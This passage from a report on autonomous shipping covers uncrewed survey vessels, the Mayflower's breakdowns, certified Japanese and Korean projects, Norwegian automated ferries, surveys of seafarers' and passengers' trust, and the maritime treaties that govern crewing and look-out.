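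The survey vessel was also an easier case, because a person ashore commands it throughout. Reach Subsea has therefore removed the crew without first having to prove that software can keep a look-out alone. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) calls the vessel fully autonomous, but Reach Subsea describes it as remotely operated and lists autonomy among its future plans.

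Operating the uncrewed vessel still takes many people. Lindgård (2026) writes in *Reach Remote Uncrewed Surface Vessel* that the master works at Massterly's centre in Horten, and that robot pilots, surveyors and other specialists work in Haugesund, Bergen, Oslo, Aberdeen and Perth. Krogness reports that the vessel needs 75 per cent fewer crew than the large ships it replaces. For a pipeline contract covering about 3,500 kilometres, Reach Subsea planned to also use a conventionally crewed vessel where the job required one.

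According to Lindgård's presentation, the vessel has an endurance of 30 days and limits of 3.5 metres for wave height and 20 metres a second for wind. A survey can usually wait for better weather, but a cargo ship halfway across an ocean may have to sail through bad weather. The sister vessel, *Reach Remote 2*, travelled from Norway to Australia as cargo on another ship and has since completed a 26-day job there by remote control.

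One problem in the first year was that seagulls nested on the satellite antennas and occasionally disrupted the connection, Kongsberg Maritime reports. A deckhand could have cleared the nest in a few minutes. With nobody aboard, the vessel depends on other ways of communicating, of which Lindgård lists several, until somebody reaches it. The designers could add spikes to the next antenna, but they would not have learned from a simulator trial that spikes were needed.

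Demand for such vessels seems healthy. Reach Subsea had about 1.8 billion kroner in outstanding bids for uncrewed work in the third quarter of 2026, and two more vessels should join the fleet in 2027, according to Quartr's *Reach Subsea Q3 2026 earnings summary*. The company as a whole made an operating loss that quarter, mainly because of low utilisation and poor margins. The uncrewed vessels also contributed to higher procurement costs. It is too early to say whether these vessels save the company money.

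### The *Mayflower*'s small faults

The *Mayflower Autonomous Ship* shows how a minor breakdown can stop a voyage when nobody can reach the broken part. The research organisation ProMare and the computer company IBM built the 15-metre trimaran to cross the Atlantic with nobody aboard. It left Plymouth, England, in June 2021 for a crossing expected to take about three weeks. After three days, part of the generator's exhaust system broke, and the team ordered the boat home.

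It left England on another attempt in late April 2022. A fault in a generator switch forced it to divert to the Azores, where people could board and repair it. It set off again, developed a fault in the circuit that charged the generator's starter batteries, and diverted to Halifax in Canada. It reached Plymouth, Massachusetts, at the end of June.

None of these faults was in the navigation software, which had attracted most of the attention. An engineer on board with tools and a few spare parts might have fixed at least some of them. Instead, the team had to bring the boat hundreds of miles to an engineer each time.

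The diversions also count in the boat's favour, because it remained under control, reached port and endangered nobody aboard. A delay of several weeks was embarrassing but acceptable for a research boat. A cargo ship has customers waiting, and if it loses propulsion close to a lee shore, as *Viking Sky* did, it may not have time to divert.

The *Mayflower* was an experimental boat, and later vessels should have fewer such faults. The British company ACUA Ocean kept its uncrewed vessel *Pioneer* at sea for more than 100 hours in June 2026 without physical intervention, 16 to 20 nautical miles off Plymouth, according to MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026). Still, 100 hours is a short test of reliability, since a merchant ship takes perhaps 200 hours or more to cross the Atlantic. If faults occur at random, 100 hours without one is compatible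 with an average of one every 33 hours, by the same 95 per cent rule used earlier for collisions.

### Japan's certified ships

Japan has certified larger autonomous ships than Norway has, but they still sail with people on board. The MEGURI2040 programme, funded by the Nippon Foundation, put four ships of different kinds through the government's inspection for autonomous ships between December 2025 and March 2026.

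| Ship | Type | Service |
|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | 66-metre ferry, up to 500 passengers | Seto Inland Sea |
| *Genbu* | 135-metre container ship, about 700 containers | Kobe to Tokyo, calling at four ports on the way |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Ship for trucks and trailers | Kushiro to Hitachi |
| *Mikage* | Container ship | Coastal trade |

Their owners describe the technology as equivalent to Level 4, a term borrowed from self-driving cars. According to NYK (2026), a ship at this level can partly operate without human intervention in specific areas or under specific conditions. The level refers to the software's capability and doesn't specify how many people are aboard.

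*Genbu* is the most relevant to future cargo ships because its builders designed it for autonomous operation from the start (Nippon Foundation, 2026), whereas engineers in earlier trials added the equipment to existing ships. It also serves a chain of busy ports, so its officers face the hard parts of the job often, rather than only at the end of a long ocean passage.

Experienced crew stay aboard the ferry and can override the system in an emergency, so they had to learn to judge when to leave it alone. The software didn't take charge as soon as the ferry passed inspection in December 2025. In its announcement of the service, *World's 1st Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry*, the foundation said it expected the ferry to start navigating at Level 4 by the end of March 2026, as the crew got to know the system.

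At an earlier stage of the programme, in 2022, the container ship *Suzaku* made a round trip of about 790 kilometres from Tokyo Bay. Orca AI, an Israeli company that supplied part of the system, said the ship sailed without human intervention for 99 per cent of the 40-hour trip and made 107 avoidance manoeuvres.

One per cent of 40 hours is 24 minutes, which could have been one long takeover in harbour or two dozen short ones among fishing boats. A single takeover at a known place might need only a pilot who boards for half an hour, while two dozen at unpredictable moments would need an officer close to the bridge throughout. The percentage alone doesn't show which happened, and a collision could still occur even with a share of 99.9 per cent.

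### A Chinese container ship and remotely steered barges

China's *Zhi Fei*, a container ship of about 117 metres, entered service in 2022 on a coastal route near Qingdao. A crew can steer it, an operator can control it from shore, or it can navigate autonomously, so its owner can use autonomy where it works and rely on a crew elsewhere. These modes describe what the equipment can do, but judging what the crew still contributes would require knowing how many commercial voyages the ship made in each mode and why people switched between them.

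On the canals and rivers of Belgium and neighbouring countries, companies have moved the helmsman ashore before the rest of the crew. The Antwerp company Seafar steers inland barges from a control centre, often with a reduced crew still aboard to handle the ropes and look after the machinery. A captain ashore can take over one barge after another instead of waiting on board while one loads or queues for a lock.

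The Dutch waterways authority has asked MARIN to survey the risks of this arrangement. MARIN's researchers started with an unattended wheelhouse and examined how a remote operator would do the tasks normally done there. They considered remote control with and without a smaller crew, and with and without software that keeps the barge on a set track. Treating crew size as a separate question is sensible, since a barge can still have crew aboard when nobody is in the wheelhouse.

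Inland barges are usually close enough to the bank for a mechanic to reach them by van, and a barge that loses power can often stop against the bank. But barges have less room for error than ocean ships because bridges, locks and pleasure boats are close by. Losing the data link would be a nuisance in the North Sea, but on a canal it could cause an accident within a minute.

### An empty bridge on the open ocean

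Under the Korean plan, a large ore carrier would sail with nobody on the bridge but still have people on board. Polaris Shipping, the ship's owner, signed the agreement in June 2026 with the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, its navigation software company Avikus and the American classification society ABS.

Avikus will define how the system should work, the shipyard will identify design changes, and ABS will review safety and the rules. Polaris will use records from its own ships to set the boundary between an attended and an unattended bridge, including how quickly crews respond, according to MarineLink. The project will produce a technical publication rather than a voyage with an empty bridge. Avikus has a head start because its existing navigation aid has DNV approval and comes as standard on the shipyard's new ships, The Maritime Executive reports.

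The longer the crew take to respond, the earlier the software has to call them. If the ore carrier and another ship approach head-on at 12 knots each, the gap closes by 0.4 miles a minute. The masters in Wróbel's survey needed 2.9 minutes on average to take over, and in that time the ships would come 1.2 miles closer. A few masters needed 10 minutes, in which the ships would come 4 miles closer.

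A loaded ore carrier also needs time to turn, so the software would have to raise the alarm well before the ships were 4 miles apart. That should be possible if the other vessel is a large ship with a good radar echo and a working AIS transmitter, but it is much harder if it is a wooden fishing boat with neither. Empty ocean is the right place to start, but the boundary should depend on what the sensors can detect in the prevailing sea as well as the number of ships on the chart.

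This arrangement keeps people aboard to make the kind of repairs that the *Mayflower* could not make on its own. Polaris would therefore save working hours without reducing the size of the crew, at least at first. The officers could rest or do other work during quiet passages, then return to the bridge near the coast and in port. This might reduce watchkeepers' fatigue more than it reduced the wage bill, provided that the company didn't respond by cutting an officer and leaving the others to cover the remaining work.

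### The late ferries at Lavik–Oppedal

The Lavik–Oppedal car ferry route, which carries Norway's main coastal road across a fjord north of Bergen, was supposed to provide a large test of automation in 2026. The operator Fjord1 ordered four electric ferries for it in February 2024, each with room for 120 cars and 399 passengers. They are to dock and cross automatically and avoid collisions, while a control centre ashore monitors and controls them in normal conditions, according to The Motorship's *Integrated systems power autonomous ferry rollout*.

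Fjord1 took over the route on 1 September 2026 with four older ferries because the new ones were late from the Tersan shipyard in Turkey, according to Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor* (2026). Fjord1 expected to receive the new ferries during the autumn and to phase them in one at a time after testing. The Motorship had reported four completed deliveries earlier in the year, but its article also describes launches, when a hull first enters the water, and Shippax's account is later and more specific.

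Shippax attributes the delay to the shipyard, so the delay is not evidence of whether the automation works. The route would still be a valuable trial once the ships arrive, because ferries repeat the same crossing many times a day. A container ship like *Yara Birkeland*, which sailed two and a half times a week in 2024, takes years to provide as much experience.

Another Norwegian ferry route, Flakk–Rørvik, already has a longer record. Kongsberg's equipment had handled more than 20,000 fully automated crossings there by 2024, including the docking. Ship Technology also reports that crew shortages allegedly caused about 1,500 cancelled ferry crossings in Norway the year before. Automatic docking alone wouldn't have prevented those cancellations, because Fjord1 would also have needed permission to sail with fewer crew.

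### Which jobs left first

The order in which jobs are removed from a ship depends on the voyage. On the Norwegian crossings, the chief engineer's job was removed first because much of it was already done on screens and help was near. On inland barges, the helmsman's job was removed first. The Korean plan starts with the ocean look-out and keeps the engineers on board.

| Vessels | What has left, or would leave | What people aboard still do |
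|---|---|---|
| *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit*, *Therese* | The chief engineer's monitoring | Supervise navigation, take control |
| Remotely steered barges | Steering, for some or all of the trip | Handle ropes, look after machinery |
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Routine steering within set conditions | Override the system, look after passengers |
| Korean ore carrier (plan) | The bridge watch on quiet ocean passages | Repairs, busy waters, emergencies |
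| *Reach Remote 1* | All work aboard while at sea | None |

The survey vessels are ahead partly because they are small. A 24-metre vessel is less dangerous to others than a loaded container ship, and a tug or a larger ship can fetch it fairly easily. It also has no cargo to lash, ventilate or keep cold. Reiner still describes sending a large cargo ship across an ocean without a crew as a longer-term challenge, for technical as well as regulatory reasons.

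Navigation usually gets easier farther from shore, but repairs get harder. Far out there is usually less traffic and nothing to run aground on, and a ship can often drift for hours without harm. But a fault that takes a mechanic twenty minutes to fix in Horten can end the voyage in mid-Atlantic if no one on board can repair it. Because coastal and ocean routes present different difficulties, it makes little sense to ask for one date when "autonomous ships" will arrive.

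The last few crew jobs are much harder to remove on ships that carry passengers. Software that docks a ferry perfectly can't carry a frightened child to a lifeboat or persuade 399 people to leave their cars. A smoke-filled car deck might require several crew members at once, even if none of them had touched the controls that day. Automating a ferry's bridge may therefore have little effect on how many people the operator needs. Surveys have examined whether passengers would accept a small ferry with no crew.

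### What operators count

Companies announce first voyages, certificates and totals of automatic crossings. They have less reason to publish how often somebody had to step in, because a customer, an insurer or a regulator might hold it against them. The operator was willing to mention the seagulls on *Reach Remote 1*'s antennas, but that story is harmless. Reach Subsea partly blamed its poor first quarter of 2026 on "some unfavourable operational events", Riviera reports, but the phrase could refer to any kind of problem on any of its ships, crewed or not.

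Totals can also leave out crossings in which someone intervened. If the captain at Flakk–Rørvik takes the controls halfway across because a kayak appears, the crossing may no longer count as fully automated. The figure of 20,000 would then include only crossings completed without intervention, and calculating an intervention rate would also require the number of crossings that began under automatic control.

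A useful report would give the hours or voyages under automatic control, the number of takeovers, the reason for each and whether the person who took over was on board or ashore. It would also help to know what the software would have done if nobody had intervened, which engineers can often find out by replaying the recorded sensor data in a simulator. Some takeovers will have been unnecessary, since a cautious master may step in long before the software would have made a mistake.

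Even with complete reports, it would take many voyages to show that a ship rarely needs its crew. Suppose *Yara Birkeland*'s crew had never needed to intervene in its first 175 voyages. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of intervention could still have been as high as one voyage in 58. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one voyage in 1,000 needs help from someone on board, the ship would have to make 3,000 voyages without needing any. At two and a half voyages a week, that would take 23 years. Four identical ships on a busy ferry route might make that many voyages in a few weeks.

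## Surveys of seafarers and passengers: does trust depend on someone being on board?

Seafarers and passengers will form opinions of ships with nobody aboard before there are thousands of recorded voyages to judge them by. Those opinions matter to owners, who need officers willing to work with the technology and passengers willing to buy tickets.

Surveys measure trust, which is how willing people are to rely on something, but not trustworthiness, which is how far it deserves that reliance. Passengers may feel safe on a ferry with faulty sensors, or nervous on one that engineers have tested thoroughly. In *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)*, Glomsrud and Bach (2023) propose to connect the two through assurance, which they define as grounds for justified confidence based on evidence and knowledge. Their employer, DNV, sells assurance, so they have an interest in the argument. But passengers can't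 test a ferry's collision avoidance themselves, so they have to rely on someone who has.

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* grounded off Massachusetts in 1995 after its GPS antenna cable came loose and the officers kept trusting the position on their screen for more than a day. Aalberg's *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* uses the case as a warning against overreliance. Its example of too little trust is *NCL Salten*, whose watch alarm was off, though it notes that nobody knew why. *Viking Sky* is a better example, because its engineers lowered the alarm limits on oil sensors they distrusted.

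The right amount of trust can be hard to keep up. If an automatic docking system works 999 times in 1,000 and a ferry docks 40 times a day, the system will fail about once every 25 days. An officer who has stopped watching will be unprepared when it does. Always docking by hand would avoid this but give up the benefit of the system. The officer should use the system and keep watching it, which is tedious when it nearly always works.

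### Seafarers trust the automation they can switch off

Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, a researcher in Trondheim, has gathered much of the evidence on seafarers. In 2023, nearly 7,000 people working on Norwegian ships answered his questions about automation. The 2,016 bridge officers among them rated their trust in the automation they already had at an average of 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust in increased autonomy averaged only 2.19 among all the seafarers, and was lowest among crews of domestic ferries, high-speed craft, small fishing vessels and work vessels.

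The gap is large, but the two scores don't measure quite the same thing. The officers responded to statements about existing equipment such as "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems", while the seafarers were asked whether autonomy would make seafaring safer. Someone who expected autonomous ships to be as safe as today's would have disagreed. The lower average also includes people who don't work on the bridge.

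Aalberg thinks control explains much of the difference. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships*, he says officers trust an autopilot because they can turn it off when they see fit. If he is right, their distrust comes from losing that ability, and an officer who could turn off the automation from a control room ashore might be less sceptical than one with no role in operating the ship.

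He and his colleagues also spent nine days on three car ferry routes and interviewed 31 seafarers. The ferries could cross automatically, and some could also dock automatically, but the system did not warn of collisions or avoid other vessels. Crews gradually came to trust it by using it, and judged it by whether it did what they would have done. They liked having two people free to look out of the window, and knowing that the ferry would stop by itself if the navigator fell ill.

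The crews sometimes relied on the automation too much. If nobody takes over near the dock, an alarm sounds and the ferry stops at a set point. The safety procedures require the navigator to take control at any alarm. In fog, some crews deliberately ignored the alarm and let the ferry make its emergency stop and hold position so they could study their surroundings before docking. Aalberg leaves open whether this was skilful adaptation or a drift towards danger. The same people told him they were sceptical about further automation.

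### Twelve themes from 1,009 officers

About half of the bridge officers, 1,009 masters and mates, also wrote comments. Aalberg and his professor, Trond Kongsvik, analysed the comments with a structural topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together. They interpreted these groups as 12 themes. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships*, in Norwegian SciTech News, lists the themes with examples. Only some of them depend on having people aboard.

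| What might meet the concern | Themes |
|---|---|
| People on board | Continued human presence; enough crew |
| People on board, unless equipment or people from shore can do the work | Important tasks such as maintenance and evacuation; emergencies |
| A person in control, possibly ashore | Human control of automation in general; the ability to override it |
| Better equipment and more testing | Reliability; backup systems; bad weather and traffic; a gradual, controlled introduction |
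| Practice and training | Seafarers' competence and alertness; user-friendly systems and trained operators |

The officers who wanted people aboard often named a task for them. One asked who would evacuate the passengers, and another asked how the ship would handle a total power failure. These problems are harder to solve from a control room than a request for an override button.

Aalberg was most surprised by officers' fear of losing their skills. Officers worried about becoming mentally lazy, and one complained that crews already expected an alarm for everything. Simulator researchers also worry about lost practice. Keeping a crew aboard mainly to monitor the ship would not remove this worry, because they too could lose practice.

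The news article presents all 12 themes as reasons for low confidence. This seems too strong, because most of the comments were constructive, and an officer who asks for a backup system may be describing what a good ship needs. The other half of the officers wrote no comments, perhaps because they were less worried or were tired of the questionnaire.

### Pride, and other surveys of officers

In *Pride and mistrust?*, Aalberg (2024) found that officers who were more committed to their profession trusted autonomy less, and that the effect was strongest among younger officers. In his presentation, he reported a 21 per cent drop in trust for each extra point of commitment on the five-point scale.

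This effect is less powerful than it sounds. Commitment averaged 4.67 out of 5, so no more than a third of the officers can have scored 4 or below, and most differed from one another by less than a point. The statistical model also explained little of the variation in trust. Proud officers are somewhat more sceptical, but pride can't be the main reason why officers in general doubt autonomous ships.

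*Risks and Benefits of Crew Reduction and/or Removal with Increased Automation* (Hannaford and van Hassel, 2021) reports a smaller survey of deck officers, with American-style licences and watches as its background. On average, the officers disagreed that replacing some of them with automation would be safe or would reduce navigational accidents. They also disagreed that fully autonomous ships could one day operate safely, and that simulation could reproduce the awareness people have on board. They expected the officers who remained to become more complacent and to rely too much on sensors. They accepted remote control centres as workplaces, but thought the operators should have experience and credentials like their own.

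Seafarers sound more positive when researchers ask about technology that would assist them rather than replace them. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues showed people two collision scenarios with advice from software. Most rejected statements that the software was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements that praised it. Neither age nor sea experience made a statistically significant difference to trust.

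The study's design may have biased the results slightly toward the assistant, because the researchers called it a "maritime assistant" to avoid provoking negative feelings and its advice was always correct. Participants seldom changed their decisions after seeing the advice, but most had little reason to because they had already judged the situation correctly. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 100 did not finish it.

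Chan's doctoral research at Newcastle University, *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (2024), compared opinion with performance. It began with a survey of 100 people and interviews with 16 maritime professionals. In the simulator studies that followed, with 50 and 60 participants, people had difficulty recognising and diagnosing faults in automated equipment. Chan blames current training and recommends adding training in behavioural skills. The results support the officers' worries about overreliance but weaken the argument that an officer on board will notice when the automation fails.

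For *The MASS Human Element* (2023), the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) and two Korean institutes held 16 interviews with representatives of seafarers' organisations. These interviews don't show how common a view is among members. They covered topics including training, working conditions, and how seafarers could get information and a say in the rules. A union may care about all of these whether or not it trusts the technology.

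### Defending their jobs, or describing them?

People who want to automate ships can reply that seafarers have an interest in saying that ships need them. Unions exist partly to protect jobs and, as Aalberg points out, the younger officers who were both proud and distrustful have the longest careers to lose.

He did not ask about job security in the survey, so his figures can't settle the matter. The ferry crews he interviewed did not appear to fear for their jobs, and he says international research shows little sign of such fear. He thinks officers worry more about how the work will change, especially about captains losing independence. In his doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), he suggests that some of the mistrust may come from an unspoken worry that seamanship will be pushed aside, which is also a personal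 interest, though not a financial one.

Other answers are hard to explain as officers simply protecting their jobs. The officers in Hannaford and van Hassel's survey neither agreed nor disagreed that cutting officers was feasible and economical, although people campaigning for their jobs could easily have called it unworkable and expensive. They also thought unions were badly prepared for autonomous shipping. Officers are also in short supply, so an individual officer may have little reason to fear unemployment.

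Self-interest doesn't make the officers' concerns wrong, so it makes more sense to check them against other evidence. Their fears about maintenance and emergencies fit the findings of Eriksen and of Wróbel and colleagues. But Wróbel's team expected fewer collisions and groundings, which counts against the belief that replacing officers won't reduce navigational accidents.

Seafarers know today's ships better than almost anyone, but very few have worked with an autonomous one. Aalberg warns that some of their opinions about autonomy may rest on rumours and vague impressions. He also says that enthusiasm for autonomy often comes from newcomers to the industry, which makes seafarers suspicious of the motives behind it. He recommends that developers publish real test results and let seafarers try the systems, since talks by experts or even colleagues don't convince them.

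Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking retired officers the same questions, or by asking respondents about an autonomous ship whose owner guarantees everyone's job. If these respondents were just as distrustful, job protection would be a poor explanation.

### A 100-metre crossing in Trondheim

Passengers have their lives at stake, though not their careers. Some of the best evidence about them comes from *milliAmpere2*, NTNU's 8.6-metre electric ferry, which carried passengers across a 100-metre canal in Trondheim in autumn 2022. *Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry* (Alsos, Saghafian and colleagues, 2024) reports almost 500 trips and more than 1,500 passengers in three weeks.

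In the first two weeks of the autonomous ferry's public trials, 884 passengers rated its safety and trustworthiness both before and after their ride, according to *Dataset on passenger acceptance during autonomous ferry public trials* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024). Researchers can use these paired answers to measure how each passenger's opinion changed. A safety host with a maritime certificate and safety training was aboard on every trip, as Norwegian rules required, and could take over if something went wrong. The measured change is therefore the effect of a slow, three-minute ride with a qualified person nearby.

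In *Interaction Between Humans and Autonomous Systems*, Petermann, Papachristos and Alsos (2023) asked 15 of the passengers to compare the host with other arrangements. Göth and Jernå asked 103 people a more general question in a Swedish web survey for their bachelor's thesis, *Smaller unmanned passenger ferries*.

| Arrangement | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A host aboard provides information | Petermann and colleagues, 15 riders | Nobody felt unsafe |
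| A screen provides information | The same riders | Nobody felt unsafe |
| No information | The same riders | 40% felt somewhat unsafe |
| Unmanned ferry | The same riders | 53% thought it less trustworthy |
| Unmanned ferry | Göth and Jernå, 103 people | 44% not comfortable travelling on one |

The screen reassured people about as well as the host did. Some trusted it more, because a person can't know everything and each host interprets things differently. Thirteen of the 15 people preferred a simple display of the trip's progress to a technical one, and one said that technical information they didn't understand made them feel rather unsafe.

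These results can't show that a screen could replace the host. The passengers imagined travelling without a host while one was on board, so the screen may have reassured them only because somebody was there to back it up. The sample is also tiny. The 53 per cent is eight of 15 people, and even if they were a random sample of all passengers, the true share could be anywhere from about 27 to 79 per cent.

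None of the *milliAmpere2* passengers rode with only an operator ashore, and the word "unmanned" leaves open whether anybody is watching from shore. Later interviews suggest that an operator ashore may do little for trust if passengers don't know that the operator exists. *User Experience of Autonomous Ferries* (Petermann, Alsos and colleagues, 2026) analysed 164 conversations with passengers from the same trial. The host was supposed not to interact with them, so that the trip would feel more like a fully autonomous one. When the ferry paused for traffic or corrected for the current, passengers tended to think it had broken down, because nobody explained what was happening. They wanted a signal that it was safe to step aboard or ashore, spoken explanations of anything unusual, and some sign that a remote operator was watching.

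### What happens to the wish for a host

*The Role of a Human Host Onboard of Urban Autonomous Passenger Ferries* (Pantelatos, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) found that participants considered a host less important as they got to know the ferry. This change was uneven and came especially after the sessions in which they experienced a crossing for themselves.

*A Mixed-Method Approach for Assessing User Perspectives in Autonomous Urban Ferries* (Pantelatos, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which about 15 residents who used public transport discussed the idea of an autonomous ferry, took a virtual trip in a full-size model, rode the real ferry and then met again to reflect. On the real trip, a leisure boat crossed ahead and the ferry stopped for it. By the end, participants recommended a see-through structure on the ferry and a host on the quay.

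A host on the quay is a sensible compromise for a ferry crossing a 100-metre canal. The host can help someone with a pushchair, answer questions and see most of what happens on board, and could serve several departures. This wouldn't work for a fjord ferry that spends 20 minutes out of the host's reach.

The researchers acknowledge that repeated meetings may have made the group more positive, particularly because the ferry's developers took part. Two safety operators were also aboard on the real trips. The participants learned that they could cross a canal without needing the host to do anything, but not that they could cross without a host aboard.

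In summer 2024, *milliAmpere2* returned for a longer trial, again with safety operators on every crossing. *Dataset on passenger experience after riding an autonomous ferry* (Veitch, Sitompul and Alsos, 2025) presents the results of a 46-question passenger survey, which included whether they would ride without a host. Of roughly 2,300 passengers, 146 responded, about 6 per cent, compared with more than half in 2022. The researchers warn of an optimism bias, because everyone who answered had already been willing to board.

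### *Estelle* keeps a captain

The Stockholm ferry *Estelle* is closer to ordinary public transport. It entered service in 2023, is 12.2 metres long and carries 25 passengers and one crew member, according to Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW*. Travel Tomorrow reports that the captain guides passengers, with support from a control room on land.

Torghatten, one of its owners, wants the ferry to eventually drive itself under supervision from shore. Vision Systems Design's *Norwegian Maritime Company Develops Autonomous Ferry* reports that the goal was to rely completely on remote supervision by the end of 2024. The Swedish research institute RISE's *rethinking emergency response on autonomous ferries* describes unmanned operation as still to come. RISE's researchers are working on what to do if a passenger falls overboard, everyone has to leave the ferry, or the connection to shore fails, which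 are problems that passenger confidence would not solve.

*Estelle*'s passengers have shown that they will board a self-steering ferry if it has a captain. According to Arvidsson's *Information at Hand* (2025), Cstrider, another Swedish company, plans to address public scepticism by having a navigator aboard while software handles the routine work. The wish for a captain may be stronger on larger ferries. *Toward a Decision Support System for Energy-Efficient Ferry Operation on Lake Constance* (2025) mentions a strong preference for a human captain on ferries carrying hundreds of passengers, but only as background to an engineering project.

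### Competence, accountability and shared risk

Passengers may need somebody aboard because they want a person who can deal with trouble, a person they can hold responsible, or a person who shares their risk. The surveys rarely separate these reasons, although each would lead to a different kind of ferry.

Competence is the strongest reason to have somebody aboard, because a competent person makes the ferry safer as well as more comforting. Holte and Wennersberg (2023), in *Analysing the Need for Safety Crew Onboard Autonomous Passenger Ships*, point out that small passenger ships often carry only as many crew as they need for an emergency. The person who steers also hands out lifejackets, so software that takes over the steering doesn't necessarily make that person redundant. But passengers can't judge competence during a calm crossing, so they probably go by a uniform and a confident manner.

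A named captain in a control room can be held accountable for a mistake without being on board, provided that passengers know who is in charge and how to reach them. Having someone on board makes it easier for passengers to complain or ask a question on the spot, though an intercom might do nearly as well.

Unlike anyone ashore, a captain aboard shares the passengers' physical risk, and so has a strong reason not to sail in dangerous weather. Passengers can also see that the captain is willing to make the trip. But sharing the risk protects passengers only if the person aboard has the skill and authority to stop the ferry; a host without them would also need rescuing in an emergency.

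People found the screen in Trondheim reassuring, even though it had no such skill and no life at risk. On a short, sheltered crossing, passengers may mostly want to know what is going on. The Trondheim finding counts against the general claim that trust requires a human aboard, but it doesn't show what would reassure people on a dark, windy fjord, where they might have to get into a liferaft.

### A host who can't steer

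An owner could keep passengers happy at lower cost by putting an attendant with no navigation training aboard. *Experiencing Urban Air Mobility* (2023) describes the same arrangement in aviation, in which a pilot flies an air taxi from the ground while a crew member who is not a pilot looks after the passengers and keeps them informed if something fails.

An attendant who cannot operate the ferry could give passengers false reassurance. Passengers who see someone in uniform near the controls may assume that person can take over to prevent a collision. They would then trust the ferry more even though it was no more trustworthy. The *milliAmpere2* results don't support using such an attendant, because the hosts on that ferry could operate it.

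An attendant who can't navigate may still deserve trust for making the ferry safer in other ways, if they are trained in first aid and evacuation and have a button that stops it. Passengers travelling late at night with strangers might also want someone in authority on board. *Robots as Hosts in Autonomous Buses* raises this concern about small driverless buses, where passengers are alone together with nobody to answer questions, and describes a Stockholm experiment with a robot as host. A robot might answer questions, but it probably couldn't break up a fight. The owner could avoid most of the false reassurance with a plain sign saying who controls the ferry and what the attendant can do.

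### Insurers, ports and other boats

Glomsrud and Bach list remote operators, kayakers, swimmers, regulators and insurers, as well as passengers, among the people who have to accept a crewless ferry. Survey evidence on insurers and ports is scarce, and their feelings matter less. An insurer can ask for test results and loss records, and can charge more when it doubts them.

Crews of other ships have to trust an autonomous vessel to behave as they expect. One officer told Aalberg and Kongsvik that he didn't want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres unless it took the same bad-weather route as everyone else. In some waters, ferry captains by custom let large cruise ships go first, even when the collision rules give the ferry priority. A ferry that took priority anyway could surprise the cruise ship's officers, and some captains told Aalberg that following the rule blindly could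 put them in danger. A person aboard who knows the custom would prevent this, but software that has learned it, or an operator ashore who used to work on the route, might too.

### What people say and what they do

Attitudes do not reliably predict behaviour. The ferry crews in Aalberg's study were sceptical about further automation, yet they used the present system more freely than their procedures allowed. An owner who considered only their opinions would have prepared for officers who refuse to use the equipment and overlooked those who rely on it too much.

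Passengers may not behave as their survey answers suggest. *Evaluating the social acceptance of autonomous ferries* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that perceived risk affects people's stated willingness to use such ferries. Some of the 44 per cent who felt uncomfortable in the Swedish survey might still board if the alternative were a long walk in the rain, and others who enjoyed a free trip on a new kind of boat might not pay for it every morning. A serious accident could quickly change both groups' minds, and people who have never experienced one can't reliably predict how they would react.

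Researchers could test whether a host matters by running the same ferry on different days with a qualified navigator, with an attendant who can't steer, and with an operator visible only on a screen. They would count how many people board, how many wait for the next crewed ferry and how many come back the following week. On days without a visible navigator, one could stay on board out of sight for safety. A study of automated shuttles, from which Veitch and colleagues drew some of their questions, used a hidden steward in this way.

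## What the law requires of people on board and ashore

A ferry's owner can't remove the captain without permission, even if passengers are willing to board without one. The country that registers a ship, called its flag state, decides how many crew the ship must carry. Treaties limit that choice, and inspectors in foreign ports can check whether a visiting ship complies with them. An owner who wants to send a crewless ship abroad therefore needs rules that many governments accept.

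### Treaties written for crewed ships

Article 94 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires a flag state to ensure that each ship is "in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications, and that the crew's qualifications and numbers suit the ship and its equipment. The article doesn't specify where the master has to be. This leaves room to argue that a master ashore can be in charge of the ship, and that a sufficiently well-equipped ship needs no crew. The counterargument is that the states that negotiated the convention took it for granted that ships had people on board. Article 94 also requires flag states to follow generally accepted international regulations, so IMO's rules influence which reading prevails.

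The main treaty on ship safety, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), requires ships to be "sufficiently and efficiently manned" but does not specify how many crew they need. The flag state sets the minimum and records it in the ship's minimum safe manning document. SOLAS also requires that a human can take over from the autopilot immediately in heavy traffic, poor visibility and other hazardous situations.

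The 1978 convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) governs training. It applies to seafarers serving on board, so read literally, it doesn't cover remote operators. Its watchkeeping rules are a bigger obstacle to moving the bridge watch ashore, because they require the officer in charge to be physically present on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom.

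UNCLOS and SOLAS also oblige masters to help people in danger at sea if they can do so without seriously endangering their own ship or the people on it. Neither treaty exempts a ship because it has no crew.

### "By sight and hearing"

Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" so that it can fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. Lawyers disagree about whether cameras and remote operators can satisfy this rule.

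On the strict reading, sight and hearing are human senses. The rule mentions other means in addition to them, so radar and cameras may help a human lookout but can't replace one. SOLAS gives this reading some support because it prescribes how much of the sea an officer must be able to see from the bridge.

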